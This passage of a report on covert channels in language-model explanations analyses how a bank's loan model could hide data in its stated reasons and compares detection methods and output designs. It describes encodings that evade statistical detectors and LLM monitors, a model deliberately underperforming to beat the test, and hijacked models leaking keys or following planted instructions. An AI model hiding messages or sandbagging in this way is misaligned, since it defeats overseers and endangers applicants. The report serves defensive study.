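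Simple codes can escape notice too. Suppose the model writes "little room" for applicants with large savings and "limited room" for the others. If half the applicants have large savings, the two phrases appear equally often, which looks like normal variation. The bank would find the pattern only by comparing the wording with the applicants' savings, so it would first have to guess what the model was hiding.

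*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) argues that a model can hide large amounts of data while its output stays within the statistical range of ordinary fine-tuned models. It proposes examining the model's internal layers with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the values those layers produce. Probes recovered secrets much more accurately from the final layers of models trained to leak them than from those of the base models. A bank that rents its model from a vendor usually has no access to those layers.

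### Asking another model whether a text looks suspicious

The bank could also show each reason to a second model and ask whether anything seems odd. This requires no sample of innocent text, and it can catch clumsy encodings. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues found that under standard conditions, models could not hide even a short message from a monitor. They could do so when they had an unmonitored scratchpad or had agreed on an encoding in advance. A loan model might have both advantages, since the bank may never receive its reasoning trace and an attacker's planted instructions could specify the code.

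A low suspicion score shows only that the text looks normal to a reader who does not know the code. Schulz and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a monitor to rate, from 1 to 10, whether an answer contained anything that did not serve its apparent purpose. It rated conspicuous insertions as suspicious but gave low scores to most of the researchers' hiding methods, although those texts contained hidden data. The researchers needed to measure how the text looked, and the monitor did that well. If the bank used it to search for hidden messages, it would miss the best-hidden ones.

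Odd wording often has an innocent cause, so a judge can also mistake harmless text for encoded text. Anwar and colleagues quote a strange passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. A judge cannot tell from the passage alone. It would help to know whether the strange words affect what o3 does next.

### Retraining a model on paraphrased reasoning

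Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.6 addressed this question for whole reasoning traces. It used a method that Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposed in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). Roger had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and compared their scores on the MATH benchmark.

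Suppose the model had learned to use a numbered list when an approach looked promising and dashes when it did not, and then to rely on the list style later. If paraphrasing scrambled the list styles, the second copy could not learn this code and should do worse.

The two copies scored almost the same, as they did in the later check of Opus 4.6. Roger also trained two versions of a weaker base model, one with no reasoning and one with a count from 1 to 3,000 in place of the reasoning. Both did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation from writing more text.

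Roger did not assume that paraphrasing removes every code. In a reply to a reader, he offered a rough upper limit instead. If paraphrasing destroys a share s of the hidden signal and lowers the score by g percentage points, then encoded reasoning accounts for at most about

g / s

points of the original score. From reading the paraphrases, Roger thought that s was at least 20%. The limit is then five times the measured drop, or about 7 points, while written reasoning as a whole improved the score by more than 50 points. He said that a drop of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal. By the same formula, encoded reasoning could then account for 25 points.

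This limit depends heavily on s. When Anwar and colleagues adapted Roger's prompt for loan summaries, paraphrasing left three of their six planted signals fully intact. For such signals, s is zero, so the formula sets no limit. Roger acknowledges that paraphrasing would not remove reasoning encoded in the meaning of the text, though he guesses that current models do little of this encoding.

### Why either result can mislead

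Equal scores do not rule out a code that survived the paraphrasing. If a paraphraser always swaps numbered lists and dashed lists, a code based on list format would still be usable with the two formats reversed. To break the code, the paraphraser has to use one format throughout or choose at random. Anwar and colleagues add that a base model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. The original model would then have an advantage that neither copy acquired.

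Paraphrasing can lower a score even when there is no hidden code, because it can also damage useful information or produce text that is harder to learn from. When Roger had the traces paraphrased in separate chunks, their style became less consistent and the scores fell slightly. When he deleted 20% of the words at random before training the weaker base model, its performance fell sharply with both original and paraphrased traces, because that model had trouble learning from damaged text.

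The check has another weakness when applied to the reasons given for loan decisions. It measures whether a text's wording helps a model solve the task the text was written for, and a reason written after the decision cannot help with that decision. If every reason carried part of a Social Security number to an outside vendor, a copy of the model trained on the original reasons and a copy trained on paraphrases could still make equally good loan decisions.

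### How the steganographic gap works

Anwar and colleagues start from the observation that people hide messages to achieve something. Simmons's prisoners want to escape, so a hidden plan must eventually affect what they do. An inspector who cannot decode a letter might still notice that it helps its intended reader more than it helps anyone else.

The method therefore compares two readers. One knows the code, and the other is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. The inspector gives both the same task, with known correct answers, and scores them with and without the suspect text. For a class of readers V, let U_V(X) be the best average score that any reader in the class can achieve from the background information X, and let U_V(X, Z) be the best average score when the reader also has the text Z. The usefulness of the text to that class is the improvement,

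I_V = U_V(X, Z) − U_V(X).

Subtracting each reader's score without the text accounts for the possibility that one reader may be better at the task. The text's usefulness also depends on the reader. A letter in French contains the same information for everyone, but it only improves the decisions of people who understand French.

Let I_rec be the improvement for the informed reader and I_sen the improvement for the uninformed one. The steganographic gap is

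Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

If the score is accuracy, the gap is a number of percentage points. Dividing by I_rec gives a normalized gap that does not depend on the units:

(I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

When I_rec is positive, a value of 0 means that both readers benefit equally, 1 means that only the informed reader benefits, and a negative value means that the uninformed reader benefits more. Negative values occurred when the researchers used a much smaller model as the uninformed reader and left most of the text readable, because the small model had more to gain from an explanation.

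### A coin-flip example

To check that the measure gives sensible results, Anwar and colleagues trained three models to track a coin through a series of flips. One reasoned without code words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third used a larger code, in which heads could be "Sun" or "East" and tails could be "Moon" or "West".

When the model with the larger code read its own reasoning, its accuracy rose by 52 percentage points, so I_rec was 0.52. The model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same text. The gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalized gap is

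1 − 0.37 / 0.52 ≈ 0.29.

Twenty-nine percent of the text's usefulness was available only to the model that had the full code. The normalized gap rose to 0.92 when the uninformed reader was the model trained without code words, and was about zero when the same model was used as both readers.

Counting unfamiliar words would have been a poor substitute for this measurement. The model without code words also read the "Sun" and "Moon" model's text. It had not learned either word as code, just as the other reader had not learned "East" and "West", but this time the normalized gap was 0.70.

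An uninformed reader can sometimes work out a simple code. When the researchers made ordinary models think for longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" text, the models worked out what the words meant more often, and the gap shrank. Testing a code on a reader that has too little time to think would therefore overstate how secure the code is.

### Three conditions for using the gap

The inspector can run the test without knowing the code, but needs a reader who knows it. The inspector must be able to show the text separately to this reader and to one who doesn't know the code, safely observe what each would do with it, and see any effect during the test. The test would miss a reader who waits months before acting on a message.

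The reason given for a loan decision can meet these conditions if it goes to the bank's own letter-writing agent. Without sending any letters, the bank could give the same reason to a copy of that agent and to an unrelated model, and ask both to predict something about the applicant.

A message to an attacker who can see the vendor's logs does not meet the conditions. The attacker knows the code, but the bank cannot test the attacker. If the bank tested another model that does not know the code in the attacker's place, both readers would gain equally and the gap would be zero, however much data the reasons carried.

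The bank also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues showed this by encoding reasoning about mathematics problems with Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and leaves digits alone. They then had the uninformed reader use the encoded text. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were still readable, but it was large when the task was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being evaluated. Similarly, a test that covered only loan decisions would miss a hidden encryption key. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of tasks, each based on a specific threat.

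The gap measures the effect on the task, so even one hidden bit can make it large. Statistical detectors, by contrast, usually find longer messages more easily.

### Signals that survive paraphrasing

Anwar and colleagues ran a harder test using the six signals planted in loan summaries. The two meaning-level signals had survived even aggressive paraphrasing. The uninformed reader was a copy of the base model trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It decided 68% of ordinary cases correctly, close to the limit of about 70% for a reader who can judge only the finances. The informed reader decided every case correctly from the original summaries. The gaps below are differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

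| Signal | Uninformed reader's accuracy | Gap on original text | Gap after mild rewriting | Gap after aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case of headings | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| List format | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or suspicious memo | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| View of education and occupation | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

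Every signal produced a clear gap on the original text, including the two that paraphrasing had failed to disrupt. Comparing the gap before and after a rewrite can therefore show whether the rewrite removed the signal. If the gap stays the same, as it did for the views on education and occupation, the signal is still there.

Two of the gaps are larger than the roughly 30 points expected, since a reader without access to the signal should still get about 70% of cases right from the finances. The summaries with capitalized or lowercase headings were longer and more hesitant than those the uninformed reader had trained on, and that reader accepted almost everyone. After it rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about a third of the measured gap came from unfamiliar writing. Rewriting did not help with the suspicious memos. Their complaints about missing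 information misled the uninformed reader, while the informed reader had learned what they meant.

The negative gaps also need careful interpretation. The definition uses the best score that an informed reader could achieve, but the researchers used a reader trained only on original summaries. Aggressive rewriting often reversed the "employment" and "job" signal, and this reader kept applying the old rule. A result of −32 shows that the rewriting made this reader's method fail, but a reader trained on the rewritten summaries might still have recovered some information.

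### Errors and evasion

The gap is accurate only if both readers perform as well as they can. If the uninformed reader underperforms, as it did with the headings, the inspector may see a code where there is none, and if the informed reader underperforms, the inspector may miss a real one.

A large gap also does not prove that anyone hid anything on purpose, because the uninformed reader may be less capable. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with uninformed readers of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable readers is better evidence of a code.

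A model that knows about the test could deliberately underperform to remove the gap. The researchers think this would be harder than cheating on an ordinary evaluation. If the model ignored its own reasoning, its sudden lack of improvement would look suspicious, so it would have to match the uninformed reader's improvement. The inspector can make this harder by concealing which model is the uninformed reader, or by using several. The experiments did not include a model that tried to cheat this way.

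### A paraphraser trained to shrink the gap

The gap, I_rec − I_sen, can also serve as a training signal. A paraphraser can reduce the gap by destroying the hidden information, which lowers I_rec, or by making it readable to everyone, which raises I_sen. Anwar and colleagues wanted the second result. They trained a small Qwen model to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning written with four code words, rewarded it for a small gap, and penalized it whenever the informed model's answer changed.

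The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap. The uninformed model gained much more from the new text than from the original, while the informed model gained about as much as before. A second paraphraser, trained without a reward for shrinking the gap, did not have this effect. So the first paraphraser had learned to make the code's content accessible without a list of code words.

Such a paraphraser could help the bank's auditors. If a loan summary used a private code for nationality, the paraphraser might state the nationality in plain words, and a reviewer could then object to it. But using it on text going to a vendor would be dangerous, because it could turn a hidden Social Security number into a readable one. The bank would have to use it only on copies that stay with the auditors.

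The method has worked on one simple task so far. Training it also requires an informed reader and a task with known answers, so a bank could train it only after finding a suspicious gap.

### When every reader can use the signal

A text can contain forbidden information even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and favorable ones for Welsh applicants, then measured the gap with the original, untrained model as the uninformed reader. With the summary, both models predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. Without it, the untrained model had done worse than the trained one, so it gained about twice as much from the summary, and the normalized gap was −1. Neither model gained anything from the summary when asked to name the applicant's nationality, so the researchers report a gap of zero for that question.

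By their definition, these summaries contained no steganography. Any capable model could pick up the tone and act on it, so the trained model had no private advantage. But nationality still determined who got a loan, which would have broken the bank's rule against using it just as much as a secret code would have.

The result for nationality is also less reassuring than it looks. In this dataset, the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones, so a reader who knew this rule could convert each predicted decision into a nationality and be right 88% of the time. The models did not do this when the researchers simply asked them for the nationality.

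The bank therefore needs a separate test for forbidden information. Using applicants whose nationality it knows, it could train one classifier to predict nationality from the summaries and another to predict it from the financial facts alone. If the first predicts better, the summaries contain information about nationality that the finances do not. The bank could also repeat DeepMind's test, which changes only the nationality in each application, and compare the summaries as well as the decisions.

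The gap is useful again if the code becomes private, as it did late in the DeepMind experiment. Anwar and colleagues note that the model's later strategy would produce a positive gap.

### Testing whether a model can hide its reasoning at all

An inspector could also try to establish that a model cannot encode its reasoning. Schulz and colleagues explain that this would be valuable because some tasks are too complex for a model to complete without writing out its steps. If the model cannot disguise those steps, and its readable reasoning contains no sign of them, the inspector can conclude that the model did not carry out the task.

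*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani et al., published December 4, 2026) proposes a test for whether a model is capable of steganographic reasoning. The test would use transfer learning, the effect that training on one task has on a model's performance at another. The proposal aims to help developers better judge how safe a model is.

Even a reliable test of this sort would answer only part of the bank's question, because a model that cannot reason in code may still be able to pass on a hidden message.

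## Ways to keep explanations while limiting the channel

Even if the bank cannot reliably detect a hidden message, it can still decide what the loan model may write and who may read it. Metere argues that a defense against covert channels counts as a security claim only if it comes with a measurement of how much information still gets through. The bank should therefore ask how many bits reach each reader under any proposed design, or why that number can't be determined.

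The loan decision has the same readers in all five designs below. The letter-writing agent and the outside vendor receive whatever the bank's program forwards, and an auditor checks some cases later. The applicant reads only the letter, so the loan model cannot send her more information than it sends the letter-writing agent.

### Free text, with and without a length limit

In the first design, every reader gets the verdict and the model's own explanation. An explanation as long as the teacher's could carry an estimated 70 hidden bits, and there is no firm limit unless the bank sets a maximum length. The explanation could also contain the sentence about the fertility clinic, or an instruction someone planted in the application.

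The second design caps the reason at 120 characters. With 95 printable characters available, the verdict and the reason together can carry at most about 790 bits, though a more realistic estimate is 75 bits. This is no improvement in the teacher's case, because that reason is only about 115 characters long and already fits under the cap. The cap stops long messages but still allows short, damaging ones such as "Pays a fertility clinic $1,700 a month", which takes 38 characters.

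A cap also makes explanations less useful to applicants. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals based on fixed rules, such as the eligibility rules for US public housing. One family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which ruled it out. One model mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

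Arunkumar V counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. The tests focused on refusals with several independent causes. When three small models wrote explanations for the applicant, removing a limit of two to four sentences raised the share of useful explanations by 10 to 25 percentage points. Keeping the limit but asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 points for the 14 open-weight models with the most room to improve.

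A bank that wants short explanations should therefore ask for all the reasons, each stated briefly. It may have no choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the official interpretation of Regulation B forbids lenders that use credit scoring from leaving out a principal reason. Arunkumar V's evidence is indirect, though, because the models were explaining a rule system's decisions, not their own.

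### One developer's replacement for the reason field

Some reason fields can shrink because nobody needs the reason. *An Action Is Not a Reason*, an August 2026 account from ConnectOnion, which makes a framework for building agents, gives an example. The developers asked an agent whether a machine was ready for release, and the agent ran a command to look up the operating system. In a `reason` field displayed above the command, the agent wrote that it needed to inspect the operating system because the user had asked it to verify release readiness.

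The sentence repeated the user's request, filled much of a phone screen, and presented the model's account of its own motives as observed fact. The developers renamed the field `summary` and asked for a short action phrase, so the same step appeared as "Check the operating system", followed by the time it took. Users can still open the command and its raw output with one click.

ConnectOnion made the change for clarity, not security, and the account includes no measurements. The summary is still free text, so it can carry a hidden message. Recordings made before the change have no summary, so the software creates a label from the tool's name. This label adds no capacity, because anyone who can see the tool call already knows the name. A bank could use such labels for routine lookups, where an auditor can see the action and its result, but an applicant who is refused needs to know why.

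### Reason codes that point to the evidence

In the third design, the model chooses reason codes and names the parts of the application that support each one. Every reader gets the same output, which for the teacher might be:

```
{
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reasons": [
    {"code": "R04", "fields": ["annual_income", "annual_expenses"]}
  ]
}
```

A program can copy the two amounts from her file, so the model cannot misstate them, and an auditor knows which facts to check.

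The pointers can carry hidden information too. Suppose the bank has 12 codes, allows up to four per refusal in a fixed order, and gives none for approvals. Without pointers, the limit is 9.6 bits per decision. Now suppose each code has three relevant fields, and the model may cite any one, any two or all three. That makes seven choices for each code, so the number of possible outputs is

1 + 12 × 7 + 66 × 7² + 220 × 7³ + 495 × 7⁴ = 1,267,274,

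where 12, 66, 220 and 495 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two, three and four codes. The limit rises to about 20.3 bits. If the software instead attaches the same fields to a code every time, the pointers add nothing and the limit stays at 9.6.

Research on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents suggests that a model's choice of fields may not show what it relied on, so letting it choose them may not be worth the extra channel capacity. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, which support the answer, from faithful ones, which the model used to produce it. A model that can answer without the documents can still look for one that agrees with its answer and cite that.

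Training agents by rewarding correct answers does not seem to stop them from citing documents after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with their base models on four datasets. The training made no clear difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made after-the-fact citations slightly more common in the other. The bank therefore loses little by having the software attach the fields.

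Codes can also be false or slanted. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The models judged each application twice, with identical finances but different neighborhoods. One version described the applicant's actual neighborhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group, and the other described a mostly white neighborhood with similar relative income. The models chose from nine standard refusal codes.

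Mistral-7B refused both versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both, it gave more reasons for the minority neighborhood. For Hispanic areas of New York, it gave an average of 3.47 codes, against 2.56 for the white neighborhood. Llama-3.1-8B cited insufficient collateral in 39.7% of these New York cases for the minority neighborhood and 25.4% for the white one, although the ratio of loan to property value was the same. A finance-specialized Llama model often cited credit history, especially for minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information.

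With a pointer, a program could catch the last of these errors by rejecting a credit-history code when the application has no credit field to point to. It would not catch the collateral code, which points to a real field. To catch that error, the bank has to change the neighborhood and compare the codes, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The models in the study were small and had to decide without facts such as credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighborhood.

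*MARS* (2026), a system for analyzing malware, ties the stated evidence to the result more closely. The language model makes claims, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule outside the model computes the score from them. Anyone who has the claims can repeat the calculation. The paper acknowledges that linking the score to the claims does not show that the claims are correct or reveal the model's internal reasoning. A bank could have its model rate an applicant's margin and job stability on fixed scales, then use a fixed rule to compute the verdict. The ratings would determine the verdict, but the model could still rate English applicants more harshly.

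None of these studies tested codes with pointers on loan decisions, so the case for combining the two rests on the counting argument and results from other tasks.

### Codes for programs, text for auditors

The fourth design gives different readers different outputs. The letter-writing agent and the vendor receive the verdict and the codes, while the model's full explanation goes into an archive that only auditors can open. The agent and the vendor can receive at most 9.6 bits per decision from the loan model. A reason like the teacher's still carries about 70 hidden bits to the auditor.

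American mortgage data already works much like this. Lenders report their reasons for refusing a mortgage as codes, which are public. If no code fits, the lender writes the reason in a text field of up to 255 characters. The CFPB decided to withhold this text from the public data because it could contain anything, including private information, and reviewing every entry before publication was not feasible, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019). The bureau was worried about lenders' careless disclosures, not hidden messages, but withholding the text keeps both from the public.

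FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, could enforce the separation with labels that record who may read each piece of data. Each field of an output can have its own label, so the bank could mark the explanation for auditors only and the codes for all readers. Someone would still have to approve the codes for release, because they draw on the same confidential file as the explanation.

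Costa and colleagues tested labels but not this whole arrangement, and the mortgage rule concerns text that lenders submit. There is no direct evidence that auditors catch more bad decisions with such an archive.

The applicant loses the most in this design because her letter can include only the reasons covered by the codes. That may satisfy Regulation B, but European law requires a fuller explanation. The bank would need a person or another model to write it without copying from the archive.

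### An explanation from a second model

In the fifth design, the loan model returns only a verdict. A separate trusted model reads the application and the verdict and writes an explanation for everyone. The loan model can then send at most one bit per decision. The second model has no such limit on its text, and it can still mention the fertility clinic or follow an instruction planted in the application. It should therefore be given only the facts its readers may know, and no tools.

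This design separates the explanation from the decision it is supposed to explain. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested how much that matters in lending. They trained two statistical models to predict which borrowers would default, and calculated how much each of 24 facts about a borrower contributed to each prediction. Then they gave three language models a borrower's details, the predicted risk and the actual outcome, and asked for the four most important facts.

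On average, the language models' choices matched only 6% to 23% of the real top four facts. Picking four at random would match about 17%. With two worked examples, the models matched 18% to 52%. But when Geng and colleagues gave the models the correct ranking and asked them to reproduce it, all but one of 3,000 outputs were perfect. The exception changed a fact about late payments in the past two years to one about the past two months.

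The test of copying used lists, not letters to applicants. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, provides some evidence on prose. Its developers gave a language model the calculations behind predictions from a trained predictor and from one with random settings, and had it explain both. The two sets of explanations had little in common, so the language model was using the evidence it received and not just general knowledge of chemistry, though this does not prove that it described the evidence correctly.

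*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports better results for explanations written without such evidence. The researchers replaced a model's explanation of its own answer with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations provided 30.2% to 35.9% of the possible improvement in predicting their behavior, and the substitutes provided 28.0% to 33.2%. The bank would therefore lose only about a tenth of this benefit if a second model wrote the explanations.

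The results differ partly because Geng and colleagues asked language models to explain statistical formulas, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asked them to explain other language models, which may weigh facts in similar ways. The bank's loan model is a language model, so that paper's result is more relevant to it. However, a second model can only guess that the first one behaved normally. If the loan model refused an applicant because she is English, the second model would probably cite her small margin instead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* warns of this outcome, in which a lender gives an innocuous reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic. The lender may not know that the reason is false.

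The bank can reduce this risk by giving the second model the actual reasons for the first model's decision. This is easy when fixed rules determine the outcome. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials in which logic software makes the decision, records how it did so and finds which conditions would reverse it, while a language model only puts the result into words.

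Arunkumar V's results also favor this approach. Without the text of the rules, the share of useful explanations from Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58%. When three small models received every reason for a refusal, an average of 95% of their explanations were useful.

A loan model has no such record of its reasons. The bank could estimate them by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model, or it could pass on the model's codes. Passing on the codes raises the limit from 1 bit to 9.6 bits, and the explanation will be true only if the codes are.

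### Comparing the designs

The table assumes 12 codes, with up to four given per refusal in a fixed order, and a free-text reason about as long as the teacher's. It counts only the bits the loan model can send.

| Design | Bits to the agent and vendor | Bits to the auditor | What readers lose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text for everyone | About 70 (estimate, no firm limit) | Same | Nothing | Hidden data, planted instructions and private facts reach every reader |
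| Text of up to 120 characters | About 75 (estimate), at most 790 | Same | Some reasons, so applicants may fix the wrong problem | Short secrets and private facts still fit |
| Codes with pointers | At most 9.6, or 20.3 if the model picks the fields | Same | Detail, and any reason not on the list | False or slanted codes, slow leaks |
| Codes for programs, text for auditors | At most 9.6 | About 70 (estimate, no firm limit) | The applicant loses detail, the auditor nothing | The text leaks from the archive or misleads the auditor |
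| Explanation by a second model | At most 1 | At most 1 | Evidence of the loan model's real grounds | A plausible but false reason, or private facts in the second model's text |

The last row has the lowest limit and also the most serious loss. With the fifth design, a hijacked loan model needs at least 128 decisions to steal an encryption key, which helps a bank that mainly fears theft. But a bank that has to find out whether nationality affects its loans can learn nothing about the loan model from the second model's text except the verdict, which it already had.

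The auditor's 70 bits in the fourth row are the other deciding figure. If the software attaches the fields, the agent and the vendor get 9.6 bits in that row, the same as with coded reasons for everyone. The choice between those two designs then depends on whether the text helps the auditor more than it endangers the bank.

### The auditor as a receiver

An auditor could be an accomplice who knows the code and reads hidden messages in the archived explanations. In most loan cases she would gain little, because she is already allowed to open the applicant's file. The danger is greater when the model can see something she can't, such as an encryption key, so the bank should keep such secrets away from the loan model.

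The bank can also limit how much text an auditor sees. If it makes 500 decisions a day and she reads five reasons chosen at random, she receives about 350 hidden bits, compared with 35,000 if she read them all. Random selection makes it hard to deliver a long message in pieces, but a model could repeat a short one in every reason.

The risk is different for an honest auditor, whom the explanation may persuade to accept a bad decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that between 5% and 15% of models' explanations of their own answers were so misleading that all five models using them predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

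This problem gets worse when people must approve many actions. Costa and colleagues warn that such reviewers can suffer from "confirmation fatigue" and that attackers can manipulate them. An auditor, like an automated monitor, should therefore judge the application and the verdict before reading the explanation.

The question a reviewer asks about an explanation also matters. Arunkumar V had three language models rate explanations of refusals. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations and could barely distinguish useful ones from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time when asked whether acting on it would get the request approved. Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time, so a bank needs to test a model before using it for this work.

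A model that reads the archive is also vulnerable to instructions planted there, and it could pass on hidden data in its own report. The bank can limit the model's report to one of a few outcomes, such as "uphold", "correct" and "escalate". A choice among these three carries at most 1.6 bits per case. The bank can limit a human auditor's report in the same way, but it cannot control what she remembers.

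### Reasons missing from the list

A fixed list can force a model to give a wrong reason when the right one is missing. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) discusses an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. If the lender tells her her projected income is insufficient, it has probably broken the law, even if it believes her profession and income are related. Under the circular, lenders should change the form or choose "other" and explain. The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular, but the rule against choosing the closest listed reason comes from Regulation B's commentary on the sample forms, which the circular quoted.

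A longer list of reasons helps and adds little channel capacity. The American sample form has 23 reasons and one open-ended entry, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If a model could choose up to four of these 24 entries, and any text it wrote for the open-ended one stayed in the archive, the channel could carry at most 13.7 bits per decision, compared with 9.6 for a list of 12.

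No list will cover everything, so the bank could add an "other" code that stops the process until a person has reviewed the case. The model would write its reason in the archive, and only the code would go to the letter-writing agent or the vendor. The reviewer would then choose an existing code, reverse the decision or write a new reason. If the same reason kept coming up, the bank would add it to the list.

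The mortgage experiment suggests that models would use this option unevenly. Mistral-7B refused some applications for Hispanic areas of New York in both versions. Among these, it chose "other" for 51.3% with the minority neighborhood and 7.7% with the white one. Applicants from the minority areas would therefore wait for a review far more often. A vendor who saw "other" could also infer a minority neighborhood with 87% confidence if half the refusals came from each kind of neighborhood.

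Telling the models to be fair made this worse. The researchers compared the two versions separately for each model, state and minority group, making 60 comparisons in all. Under the ordinary prompt, the models chose "other" significantly more often for the minority neighborhood in 20 comparisons. When the prompt included an instruction to make unbiased decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the number rose to 35. A bank that adds an "other" code should therefore track who receives it and how long they wait.

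An "other" code also works only if the model uses it. Suppose the loan model refused the teacher because of her profession but chose the code for high expenses. Her expenses are high, so a program that checked the code against her file would accept it, and no review would take place. Rerunning the application with a different profession could reveal the real reason.
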